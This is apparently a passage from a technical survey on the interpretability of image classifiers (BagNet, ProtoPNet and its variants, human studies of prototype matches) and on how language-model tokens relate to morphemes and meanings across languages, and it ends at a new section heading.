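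On textures, the linear classifier did no better than chance. Fawzi and colleagues cut patches of 12 by 12 pixels at random from photographs of bark and woodgrain. The classifier identified the correct texture for 49.5% of patches, and for 49.1% on a second pair of textures. A non-linear classifier given the same pixels scored 98.5% and 90.1%. Because a random cut can start anywhere in a texture, every position in the patch has about the same average brightness. The researchers had also scaled all patches to the same overall strength. This left almost nothing for a weighted sum of pixels to use, because the information lay in how the pixels combine, as it did in the ring.

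The same kind of model did far better on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with an error of 8.2%, compared with 1.4% for the non-linear classifier. MNIST's creators had scaled every digit to a standard size and centred it on an empty background, so a pixel in the middle of the frame has a rough meaning. It usually falls on the stroke of a 1 and in the hole of a 0. This may explain why the model did better on digits than on textures, though Fawzi and colleagues did not test that explanation. Someone who printed the weights for "0" as a picture could expect to see that ink in the middle counts against it. This is about as close as a pixel comes to having a fixed meaning, as a table column does, and it depends on the pictures being aligned beforehand.

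Learned features improve accuracy without making the model easier to read. A linear classifier over all the pixels told deer from horses in CIFAR-10 with 72.6% accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues then trained a model that first computes a few features, each a weighted sum of the pixels that is set to zero if it falls below a threshold. With only two of these features, the model reached 77% accuracy. The part of the model that predicts the label has two terms, fewer than the CHADS2 stroke score, but neither feature is something a person could name or check in a photograph of a deer.

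### Evidence added up over patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, tried a larger primitive, the image patch. Their network, BagNet, adds up evidence from small patches roughly as a bag-of-words classifier adds up evidence from words. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

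BagNet considers every square patch of $q$ by $q$ pixels, where $q$ is 9, 17 or 33 depending on the version. A stack of convolutional layers turns each patch into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns those features into 1,000 scores, one per class. The model then averages the scores for each class over all the patches:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} e_c(p)$$

Here $e_c(p)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in patch $p$, and $N$ is the number of patches. The model predicts the class with the highest average evidence.

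Suppose a picture had only four patches, with scores of 9, 3, 0 and 0 for the class "tench", a kind of fish, so the average is 3. If covering the first patch drops its score to 0, the average falls by 9/4, to 0.75. It would fall by the same amount whatever the other three patches contained. Real BagNet patches overlap, so two changes close together can affect the same patch, but the effects of changes more than $q$ pixels apart add up exactly.

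A drawback of this additivity, as Brendel and Bethge point out, is that a picture of five separate wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the model does not account for whether there is a frame or a saddle between the wheels.

Classifying images from small patches reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is the share of pictures whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. With 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the picture's area, BagNet reached 80.5%, matching AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. Older models that added up hand-designed patch features reached at most 75%, while the best network that Recht and colleagues tested reached 96%.

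Because the model adds up the scores of the patches, Brendel and Bethge could map how much each patch of a picture contributes to any class. They also ran the model over all the validation pictures and collected the patches with the strongest evidence for each class. For the tench, these were often patches of fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch, so fingers predict the fish well. The model identified book jackets mainly by their text, which led it to confuse them with printed T-shirts and websites. It classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of sliced cucumber looked like the edges of green apples.

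A person can read these and object to them. Anyone can see that fingers are not part of a fish and that the model would probably fail on a tench in a pond. A linear model over pixels gives a reader nothing similar to object to.

However, only the addition is transparent. The score of a single patch comes from a deep network, and a 33-pixel patch contains 3,267 numbers, more than an entire CIFAR-10 picture. A person can see that a patch shows fingers, but could not work out without the model that it should score 9 for "tench" rather than 2. A patch score therefore fails the working definition's requirement that a person be able to judge a value independently. Brendel and Bethge limit their claim accordingly, using "interpretability" only for how the model combines patch evidence into a decision.

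BagNet also lacks a vocabulary, the finite list of inputs that a word classifier has. Older patch models had a similar fixed list of "visual words", each standing for a cluster of similar patches. Brendel and Bethge left out the clustering because they saw no benefit for interpretability. They show the top-scoring patches for each class, but a new patch can contain any combination of pixels, and the only way to find its score is to run the network.

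Brendel and Bethge masked separate parts of a picture, individually and all together, to test whether the effects added up in networks other than BagNet. In VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. BagNet may therefore be less accurate than these networks partly because a sum over patches cannot represent relations between distant parts of a picture.

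### How ProtoPNet compares parts

A BagNet map shows where the evidence is, but not why a patch received its score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) observed in *This Looks Like That* that people often identify a bird by comparing its head or wing with that of a typical member of the species. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, explains a score with an example. It learns prototypes, which are reference parts that can be shown as patches of training pictures.

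They trained it on CUB-200-2011, a set of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species and 2,000 in all. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of between 128 and 512 features. A prototype is a list of the same length. If $d_{pj}$ is the distance between the features at position $p$ and prototype $j$, the similarity score of the prototype is

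$$g_j = \max_p \; \log\frac{d_{pj}^2 + 1}{d_{pj}^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the distance is small. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.61, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.69.

Taking the maximum means that only each prototype's best match in the picture counts. The match's location doesn't affect the score, and a second good match adds nothing. Every prototype has a best match, even if it is a poor one, so the model can always highlight a region.

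The last step is a linear model over the 2,000 similarity scores:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j$$

The weight $w_{kj}$ starts at 1 if prototype $j$ belongs to species $k$ and at −0.5 otherwise. A final round of training pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull". In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for similarity to a typical head of that species and 4.392 for similarity to a typical wing. With a weight of 1 each, these scores would add 10.891 points to the species' total.

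During training, the network learns to place at least one patch of every picture close to a prototype of the picture's species and to keep patches away from the prototypes of other species. The researchers then replace each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training picture of its species, so they can show each prototype as a piece of a real photograph.

Chen and colleagues argue that the network actually classifies images by these comparisons, whereas many explanation methods try to reconstruct a network's reasons afterwards. The method needs only the name of the species, not labels for heads or wings. On cropped pictures, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six network types. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the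 time, but roughly tripled the number of prototypes on the score sheet.

Chen and colleagues compare the last step to a scoring sheet, and it does have the form of one, but the entries on the sheet remain uncertain. A doctor who fills in CHADS2 can check independently whether the patient has diabetes. The equivalent for ProtoPNet would be a person who looks at the two patches and judges their similarity roughly as the network does. Brendel and Bethge had already doubted this in response to the ProtoPNet work, noting that two images can have similar internal features without sharing anything that a person would recognise.

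### What the similarity score responds to

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can follow ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They tested whether ProtoPNet meets this condition by trying to create mismatches in both directions.

Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for image patches that the network matches but a person would not. They took bird pictures that the network classified correctly and added faint noise optimised for this purpose. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and the pictures looked the same to a person. But in one of them, a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head before. The network still named the right species in every case. They concede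 that this result is not very surprising, since researchers have long known that neural networks are vulnerable to carefully chosen noise.

The test in the other direction used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. The researchers compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and trained three ProtoPNets on the resulting dataset. Then they took compressed test pictures that a network classified correctly, recorded the score of the best-matching prototype, and gave the network the same pictures without compression. The bird, its pose and the background were unchanged, but the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell.

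Compression was a real clue to the species in this dataset, but the explanation did not show that the networks were using it. A reader would have seen a head matched with a similar head and concluded that its shape or colour explained the score, when part of the score came from the compression. Something similar could happen in practice if the pictures of sick and healthy patients came from different scanners. People easily notice an absurd match in a picture of a bird, but Hoffmann and colleagues worry that they would miss one in a medical image. They call for caution but do not reject prototypes in general. Training on altered pictures made ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate.

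Even a sensible match can be ambiguous. If the network matches a white pelican's beak with another beak, the reason could be the orange colour, the shape of the beak or the white neck beside it. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) measured how much each visual property mattered by changing one at a time and recording how far the similarity score fell. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or the contrast, warped the shapes, or smoothed away the texture.

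One prototype came from a spotted catbird, a green bird with a dotted pattern. The network rated it highly similar to a patch from another species with different colours, which a person might take for a mistake. The test showed that texture, contrast and shape produced the match and that hue was unimportant. The prototype therefore represented something like "dotted", though a person who saw only the prototype might well have guessed "green".

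This analysis makes a prototype easier to interpret, but it covers only the properties the researchers thought of, which did not include compression traces. It also works by running the network again on altered pictures, so the reader still depends on the model to find out what its inputs mean.

### How people judge the matches

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked paid online participants to judge the prototypes of ProtoPNet and five later variants, using pictures of birds, cars, and several kinds of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. In one experiment, participants compared 1,156 pairs of matches and chose the match in each pair whose two marked regions were closer in concept. They chose ProtoPNet's match 64.5% of the time. Only one variant, TesNet, did better, at 71.9%.

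Because this kind of comparison can't show whether the preferred option is good, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,984 new pairs and let participants answer "both" or "none". In separate experiments, participants judged whether a prototype's marked patch showed a relevant part of the subject, and tried to predict the model's decision from its ten strongest prototypes.

| Model | Prototype acceptable by itself | Match looks similar | Decision predicted correctly |
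|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

Participants predicted ProtoPNet's decisions almost perfectly but accepted only about 40% of its matches as similar. They could follow the label predictor without agreeing with the similarity scores it used. The problem is clearer with TesNet, where people found nearly all the prototypes meaningful but still rejected most of the matches. Even when a prototype clearly shows a wing, a new picture can score highly for "wing" without containing a similar one.

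Davoodi and colleagues explain why a prototype network can classify images accurately even when its matches are poor. To classify a picture correctly, the network only needs to place it closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of any other class. When they trained TesNet on seven classes of animals with a single prototype for each, it was right about 88% of the time, although the matched regions had very little in common.

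The 96% was measured under favourable conditions. The researchers kept only pictures for which the ten strongest of about 2,000 prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. Each prototype was labelled with a class number and a relative confidence, so participants could get the answer by checking which number appeared most often and with the most confidence. ProtoPool's prototypes can belong to several classes, which made this counting difficult. Its decisions were also hard to summarise, since only 12% stayed the same when the model kept just its top ten prototypes.

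A different study found that people could barely use ProtoPNet's explanations to tell what it had predicted. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed online participants ProtoPNet's visual explanations for its two most probable bird species, without the class probabilities, and asked which species it had predicted. Participants were right 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The task was harder because the model considered both species plausible and because participants had to compare the pictures by eye instead of counting labels. The two studies are compatible because people can add up scores they are given even if they cannot reliably reconstruct those scores from the patches.

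ProtoConcepts, a method proposed by Ma and colleagues, shows several training patches for each prototype. It defines a prototype as a ball in feature space instead of a single point, and every training patch inside the ball counts as an equally good example. The reader can then look for what the displayed patches have in common. If they are all the same shade of blue but show different parts of the body, the prototype probably represents the colour.

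The extra patches can correct a false impression of what a prototype represents. ProtoPNet matched a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a prototype that showed a red throat, which is what a birdwatcher would look for. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype also included patches with grey throats, and Ma and colleagues concluded that it represented a broader pattern of the grey head and the transition to the white breast. Participants who saw several patches picked the predicted species 62.1% of the time, and the models' accuracy stayed about the same.

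The improvement is statistically clear, but people still misjudged nearly four in ten cases. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no explicit meaning, so readers have to infer it by looking. They add that some useful visual patterns, such as a type of breast tissue in a mammogram, may have no everyday name.

### Prototype and patch models since 2024

The displayed patch may also leave out parts of the image that affected the score. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues point out in *This actually looks like that* (2024) that ProtoPNet uses a map of similarity scores to crop the patch, while the features behind those scores depend on a much larger area. In ResNet-50, a common choice for the convolutional part, one position on the final grid can draw on a region of 427 by 427 pixels, which is larger than the entire picture in the original bird experiments. A box around a woodpecker's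 head marks the position of the best match, but the score may also depend on the wing or the tree.

Proto-BagNet combines prototypes with a BagNet, which computes the features so that each prototype covers exactly 33 by 33 pixels. It averages the five best matches instead of taking the single best one. The researchers trained it to recognise drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in eye scans. When they blanked out everything except the matched patches, the model's performance hardly changed, which confirms that its evidence was in the regions it displayed.

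An eye specialist who saw the five disease prototypes without any context could describe each one, for instance as "soft drusen" or "typical drusen". On 40 scans in which a specialist had marked the drusen, about 84% of the matched patches contained them. These prototypes come closer to human-meaningful primitives than anything in the bird experiments, though the evidence comes from one clinician and ten prototypes. Drusen also suit the method unusually well because they fit into one patch and doctors already have a name for them.

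Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of test scans correctly, compared with 99.8% for ProtoPNet. Judging by its recall, it missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet missed one. Djoumessi and colleagues call the overall performance comparable but acknowledge that some of their changes for interpretability compete with accuracy. Whether about 14 more missed cases are acceptable depends on how doctors use the system.

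BagNets remain in use as components of larger models. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) uses BagNet-33 to extract local features from medical images of a group of muscle diseases and combines it with a second branch that processes the whole image. The local branch still shows which regions it responds to, but the diagnosis no longer depends on the patches alone.

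*SIC* (2025) classifies a picture by how similar it is to a few representative training images of each class. It builds its network from layers called B-cos, which allow each score to be divided exactly among the input pixels. Because the effective weights change with every picture, this division shows which pixels contributed to one picture's score but doesn't provide a rule that carries over to the next.

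Most prototype models still follow ProtoPNet's scheme. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the general form as taking the maximum similarity over patches, then computing a linear score for each class. The models differ in how they learn their prototypes and measure similarity.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reserves a few output channels for each class in advance, for example three, instead of learning prototypes. It then trains the network to respond in those channels to images of that class. At every position in the image, the channels share a total of 1, so one region cannot fully support two prototypes. The model takes each channel's highest value across the image. Its decision rule is stated in terms of distances, but it amounts to adding up these values for each class and choosing the class with the largest sum, which is simpler than most scoring systems.

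Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL is more accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and the best of the interpretable models on most of five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. If the result holds more widely, interpretable structure of this kind need not reduce accuracy. But the simple part of the model is again the label predictor. OPAL does not tie a prototype to a training patch, so a reader sees where a channel responded in the new picture and has to work out what the channel stands for from many such pictures. Djoumessi and colleagues' argument also applies, because a position on the feature grid of an ordinary convolutional network depends on a wider area than the displayed patch.

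The field as a whole has not overcome these problems. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype models published from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 42 dealt with images and only two with text. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that their search method may partly explain the fall, but that the difficulty of the open problems may also have slowed research. They judge that prototype models are still less accurate than ordinary networks, though OPAL's results are now evidence against this for some datasets.

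The main concern about prototypes is their quality. Training the same model twice can produce different prototypes, and there is no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is. Tests with experts on real tasks are rare because they are expensive. Prototypes can, however, reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. In a model for skin lesions, some of the prototypes for harmless lesions showed coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions, a shortcut anyone could recognise on seeing it.

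Elhadri and colleagues conclude that the design of prototype models does not by itself make them interpretable in practice, because the models learn their prototypes without any supervision that would give them human meaning. One remedy they propose is to label the prototypes and combine them with the concept bottleneck approach, which predicts named concepts before the answer.

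## Measurements of how tokens relate to words and meanings

Unlike a photograph, text is already divided into words that people understand. But a language model receives text as tokens, and the algorithm that produces them doesn't take meaning into account.

A token carries more meaning than a pixel because its meaning does not depend on its position, but less than a table column, which records the same attribute for every case. The token "refund" appears in a complaint whether the customer wants a refund, has received one or is complaining about someone else's. The usual method of making tokens also produces many that are not words.

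### Byte-pair encoding on five words

Nearly all current language models use some form of byte-pair encoding, or BPE. As Berman (2025) explains in *The Morphemic Origin of Zipf's Law*, the algorithm starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit. It stops after a fixed number of merges.

In an example corpus, "looks" occurs 4 times, "books" 3 times, "walks" 5 times, "jumped" 6 times and "cooled" 3 times. The pair k–s occurs in "looks", "books" and "walks", so its count is 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. The pair o–o has a count of 10 and e–d a count of 9, and no other pair has more than 7. The algorithm merges the most frequent pair, so it joins k and s first. After each merge it counts again, treating the new unit as a single symbol.

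| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Symbols left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k + s | 12 | ks | 102 |
| 2 | o + o | 10 | oo | 92 |
| 3 | e + d | 9 | ed | 83 |
| 4 | oo + ks | 7 | ooks | 76 |

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that has a meaning or a grammatical function. In Berman's example, "rebuilding", re- means "again", build carries the core meaning and -ing marks an ongoing action. The third merge in the toy corpus produces a morpheme, the past-tense ending -ed. The first merge joins k and s across a morpheme boundary, since the k belongs to "look", "book" and "walk" and the s is an ending. After the fourth merge, the corpus contains "l + ooks" and "b + ooks", and none of these pieces has a meaning.

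Even the token "ed" does not reliably mark the past tense. The tokenizer applies the same merges to "bed" and produces "b + ed", although "bed" is not a past-tense word.

BPE optimises compression, as the last column of the table shows. Each merge shortens the corpus by one token for every occurrence of the merged pair, so merging the most frequent pair shortens it the most at that step. Shorter sequences take less compute to process, which is a good reason to use BPE, but the procedure doesn't take into account whether a unit means anything.

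Full-sized tokenizers make similar cuts. In *MinGram*, Land (2026) trained several tokenizers on the same 5 GB of English web text, each with 32,768 learned tokens. BPE cut "spaceship" into sp + aces + hip and "coloured" into col + oured. Unigram, which starts with a large list of candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones, produced space + ship and colour + ed.

### Fragments, variants and senses

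A tokenizer may split "spaceship" into pieces that include "aces" and "hip", which are English words unrelated to spaceships. If a linear model that sorts medical complaints gives the token "hip" a high weight, a reader would approve of that weight but would not expect it to apply to a message about a toy spaceship. Searching the message for "hip" would not reveal the mistake, because whether a string counts as a token depends on how the tokenizer split the surrounding word. Counting whole words instead avoids this problem.

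The same word can also be represented by different tokens. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to it, so "refund" after a space and "refund" straight after a quotation mark are different entries in the vocabulary. Variants such as "Refund", "REFUND" and the misspelling "refudn" can add further entries or be split into pieces. A linear model over tokens has a separate weight for each entry, so a reader who wanted to know how it treats refunds would have to find the weights for all these entries.

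Whole-word vocabularies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Altinok (2026) found in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* that inflections, capital letters and hyphens split a single Turkish dictionary word into many rare vocabulary entries.

Splitting text into better tokens does not separate the senses of a word. A customer may dispute a charge on a bill, a defendant may dispute a charge in court, and a phone may lose its charge overnight. The token is the same each time, so a linear model gives it the same weight. A column headed "criminal charges" would count only the court sense. The 2-gram "criminal charge" identifies that sense only where the two words are adjacent.

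### Alignment with morphemes across languages

How often tokens coincide with meaningful parts of words depends on the language and the tokenizer. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, examined whether the tokenizers of five language models split words at the boundaries between these parts. They took the words from a large collection of grammatically annotated text and found the boundaries by comparing each word with its dictionary form. For example, comparing "launched" with "launch" gives launch + ed.

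They scored the cuts by precision, the share of a tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and recall, the share of morpheme boundaries at which the tokenizer cuts. If the correct division is book + s and the tokenizer produces boo + k + s, one of its two cuts falls on the only morpheme boundary, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1.

Average precision ranged from 0.11 for BLOOM to 0.23 for XGLM, so at least three quarters of the cuts were in the wrong place. Recall ranged from 0.33 for BLOOM to 0.56 for Llama 2. Arnett and colleagues attribute Llama 2's high recall to its tokenizer cutting words into many pieces; a tokenizer that separated every letter would have perfect recall.

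These figures cover only words with at least two morphemes, so they do not mean that three quarters of all tokens are meaningless. Common words are often single tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports 1.36 tokens per word for GPT-4o in English posts.

The method is also too strict with languages that build long words, because it recognises at most one prefix, one stem and one suffix. The Turkish word *kitaplarımızda*, "in our books", consists of *kitap* (book), *lar* (plural), *ımız* (our) and *da* (in). A tokenizer that made those three cuts would have a precision of 1/3, because the method treats everything after *kitap* as a single suffix. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) made this criticism of an earlier version that covered 22 languages, and *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), which develops a similar test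 for Irish, repeats it. The earlier version seemed to show better alignment in languages that string morphemes together, such as Turkish, than in languages that fuse them, such as German. When all boundaries counted, neither group scored consistently higher.

Arimbur and colleagues avoided the restriction by using lists of about 59,700 Hindi and 42,300 Marathi words with every boundary marked. They compared nine public tokenizers with a baseline that cuts after every character. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only if both are high.

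| Tokenizer | Hindi precision | Hindi recall | Hindi F1 | Marathi F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut after every character | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In Hindi, DeepSeek's tokenizer split words no more precisely than splitting after every character would. The Sarvam models, built by an Indian company for Indian languages, did best, but their tokenizer split only 27% of the Hindi words and 15% of the Marathi words entirely correctly. With GPT-4's older tokenizer, a token of Hindi or Marathi text averaged about one character, which has little more meaning to a reader than a pixel.

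The results also apply to newer models. OpenAI's software library assigns GPT-4o's tokenizer to GPT-5, and Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 splits plain text exactly as DeepSeek-V3 does. These researchers work for a firm that is developing a rival tokenizer. They left that tokenizer out of this comparison and have published their code and counts.

The reference word divisions are a weak point in all such tests. *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (Stephen and Libovický, 2026) points out that one German reference divides *Wolkenkratzer* (skyscraper) into four parts and another leaves it whole. The paper's own score needs no such reference. It estimates how reliably each token occurs with a particular grammatical label, such as "plural" or "past tense". A token that occurs mainly in plural words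 therefore scores much higher than a random fragment.

In ten languages, Unigram generally scored better than BPE, and small vocabularies usually scored better than large ones. The advantage of small vocabularies may be partly an artefact, because they split words more often and the new score correlates closely with recall but hardly at all with precision.

Land used the same score to measure what is lost when a tokenizer compresses text more. Averaged over English, German and Finnish, Unigram scored 1.50, BPE 0.71, and PathPiece, a method that aims for as few tokens as possible, 0.54. Across six languages, PathPiece needed only 2.4% fewer tokens than Unigram, which is too small a reduction to justify the lower score if the goal is readable tokens.

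Some morphemes cannot be tokens. In Arabic, the consonants k-t-b carry the idea of writing, and the vowels between them make *kataba* (he wrote) or *kātib* (writer). A token is an unbroken run of characters, so no cut can isolate k-t-b from *kātib*. Arnett and colleagues had to leave Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic out of their study because too few words in those languages divide into a stem and an ending. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026), which tests Arabic tokenizers, separates finding a boundary from recovering a whole morpheme, which requires the right cut at both ends. Recovering whole morphemes is the stricter test and matters more for a transparent model, because a tokenizer that splits "books" into boo + k + s has found the boundary before the "s" but produced no token that means "book".

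Developers of language models have little reason to align tokens more closely with units of meaning. Arnett and colleagues compared alignment with performance on seven sets of tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance, and results were slightly worse where alignment was better. Earlier studies disagree about whether alignment helps, and Arnett and colleagues do not consider their result final. But large networks evidently perform well on tokens that a person could not interpret, so better language models will not necessarily have more readable tokens.

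### Segmentation learned during training

A tokenizer normally does its work before training begins, and the model has to accept the result. Meyer and Buys instead let the model choose the cuts while it learns to predict text. The word "dogs" has three places to cut and therefore eight possible segmentations, from the whole word to four single letters. The model calculates the probability of a text $S$ as a sum over all of them:

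$$p(S) = \sum_{T \in \pi(S)} p(T)$$

Here $\pi(S)$ is the set of possible segmentations and $p(T)$ is the probability of a segmentation $T$. Training raises the sum of these probabilities, and the segmentations that make the text easiest to predict gain the largest shares. The researchers can stop training at any point and find the most probable segmentation.

Meyer and Buys (2025), in *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages*, trained such models on 4 to 13 million words of Setswana, English and isiXhosa. Setswana writes many morphemes as separate words, while isiXhosa joins them into long words. In the first fifth of training, the points where the models cut words changed quickly and moved towards morpheme boundaries. The Setswana cuts then stabilised. The English and isiXhosa models shifted to cutting words more finely before their cuts also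 became more stable.

The models ended up with 1.66 pieces per word in Setswana, 1.8 in English and 3.05 in isiXhosa. The isiXhosa model learned to divide *umntu* (person) into *um* and *ntu*, which are real morphemes. As it divided words more finely, it found more of the true boundaries but also made more false ones. The English model first divided "assuming" into *assu* + *ming* and later into *a* + *ssum* + *ing*, which isolates the ending but breaks the stem.

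In a fourth stage, Meyer and Buys trained the models further to write isiXhosa sentences from structured facts. The pieces became even smaller, and names in particular broke up into letters. The isiXhosa model scored 19.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, while the best model with fixed units scored 13.2. Training took about ten times as long.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026) applied the method to two newer kinds of English model. The models' cuts again moved towards morphemes during training, but their F1 scores stayed well below the 42.9% reached on the same words by Morfessor, a program made to find morphemes without labelled examples. Random cuts would have scored about 11.6%. One model found "play + ing" and "sand + box", while the other produced "jumpi + ng". Part of the shortfall comes from limiting pieces to five letters, which meant that "kitchen"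 could not stay whole.

One of Meyer's models, which learned where to divide text, averaged 53.7% on tests of grammar and everyday knowledge after training on 100 million words, compared with 49.4% for a similar model with a fixed tokenizer. The advantage disappeared after both models received further training on specific tasks, and learning the divisions had required about five times the computing time. Learned segmentation can make better use of scarce text, but the units that help a model predict text only partly match the units a person would name.

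### Morpheme tokens in Turkish

People can also supply the morphemes. Turkish is a good test because it puts so much grammar inside words. *Gelmeyecekti*, "was not going to come", consists of *gel* (come), *me* (not), *yecek* (future) and *ti* (past). Morpheme tokens make *me* a separate unit that recurs in thousands of verbs, instead of leaving the negation inside one long, rare whole-word token.

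Altinok trained small neural networks on Turkish text divided into letters, whole words or morphemes, and drew heatmaps of how strongly each token influenced a decision. In classifying sentiment, the morpheme model gave high weight to negation suffixes. In labelling parts of speech, it usually gave more weight to the endings for number, case and tense than to the stems. In identifying names, it relied on dates, apostrophes and case endings. A reader who knows Turkish can recognise all of these as sensible clues.

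The whole-word model was nearly as readable on sentiment, where its heatmap highlighted words such as *klişe* (cliché) and its accuracy was about 85%. But in classifying sentences as grammatical or not, its weights were faint and scattered, and it performed worse than chance. On names, its F1 was about 0.5, compared with 0.70 for letters and about 0.75 for morphemes.

This is evidence that the units are readable, but it doesn't show that the models are. The heatmaps cover only a few sentences, the networks behind them are not transparent, and Altinok did not test whether readers understood the decisions any better. The morphemes also came from software built using knowledge of Turkish grammar, so people had already done much of the work of making the inputs meaningful, as they do when they design the columns of a table.

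Ordinary tokenizers did not find these units reliably at any vocabulary size. Altinok trained WordPiece, which is similar to BPE, at several vocabulary sizes. Boundary F1 was 0.63 with 5,000 tokens, 0.68 with 32,000 and 0.61 with 52,000. Small vocabularies break up stems, while large ones store frequent inflected forms whole and split related forms away from morpheme boundaries. *Evleriniz* (your houses) became *evlerini* + *z*, although its morphemes are *ev*, *ler* and *iniz*. The best size is uncertain because Altinok excluded several sizes, including 20,000, at which some tokenizers had split words almost into single letters.

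### How models combine pieces into words

If the input contains only fragments of words, the model has to combine them into words. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) examines how six models do this: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Aya Expanse, Qwen2.5 and Falcon. Each model turns a token into a vector of thousands of numbers, which every layer revises.

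They chose 3,432 English words that all six models have as single tokens and that can also be divided into two other tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They fed the whole word and the two pieces to the model separately and recorded the vectors. Then they tested whether the pieces add up to the word:

$$W(v_{\text{li}} + v_{\text{mit}}) \approx v_{\text{limit}}$$

$W$ is one rotation or reflection used for all words. Peng and colleagues fitted it on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687, counting how often the word closest to the result was the right one.

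Addition worked better than multiplication or subtraction in every model. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse it worked well in all layers, and in Qwen2.5 and Falcon it worked until the last few. But the two Llama models showed a moderate match before the first layer and almost none afterwards. When the researchers fed both pieces in together, so the models could process them in context, the Llama models also showed a strong match in their middle layers.

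Words with real internal structure, such as "prepared", matched better than roots such as "limit". The sums also retained some information about that structure. A simple classifier given only a sum could tell roots from other words with an F1 above 80%, compared with about 56% for guessing.

Addition is about the simplest way to combine two things, and a transparent model also adds up its inputs, but the terms here are long lists of unnamed numbers, and "li" has no meaning of its own to contribute to "limit". Splitting "limit" is also artificial, since these models would normally receive it as one token. The experiment shows that the vectors of pieces and words are related in a simple way in most of the models, but not that the models add pieces together when they process text. It covers only English words split into two pieces. Because Peng and colleagues presented the words without sentences,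 it also cannot show how a model distinguishes a charge in court from a charge on a bill.

### Units that need no learned encoder

Frequent English words and some endings already appear as tokens. A fixed rule can restore other units that are missing. Joining a text's tokens reproduces the original characters exactly, so a few lines of code can rebuild "spaceship" from its three pieces, split the text at spaces and convert capitals to lowercase. This removes the fragments and most of the variants without any training, and a person can check every step. Chinese and Thai need further processing because they do not put spaces between words, and Turkish and Hindi need a grammatical analyser to separate the morphemes.

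No such rule recovers the sense of a word, or what a sentence asserts about it. That information lies in how the words combine, and a language model has to compute it in its layers. A transparent model of text therefore does better with words than with tokens as its primitives, but it still has only the information that words provide before their context is taken into account.

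## Benchmarks of n-gram classifiers and word rules

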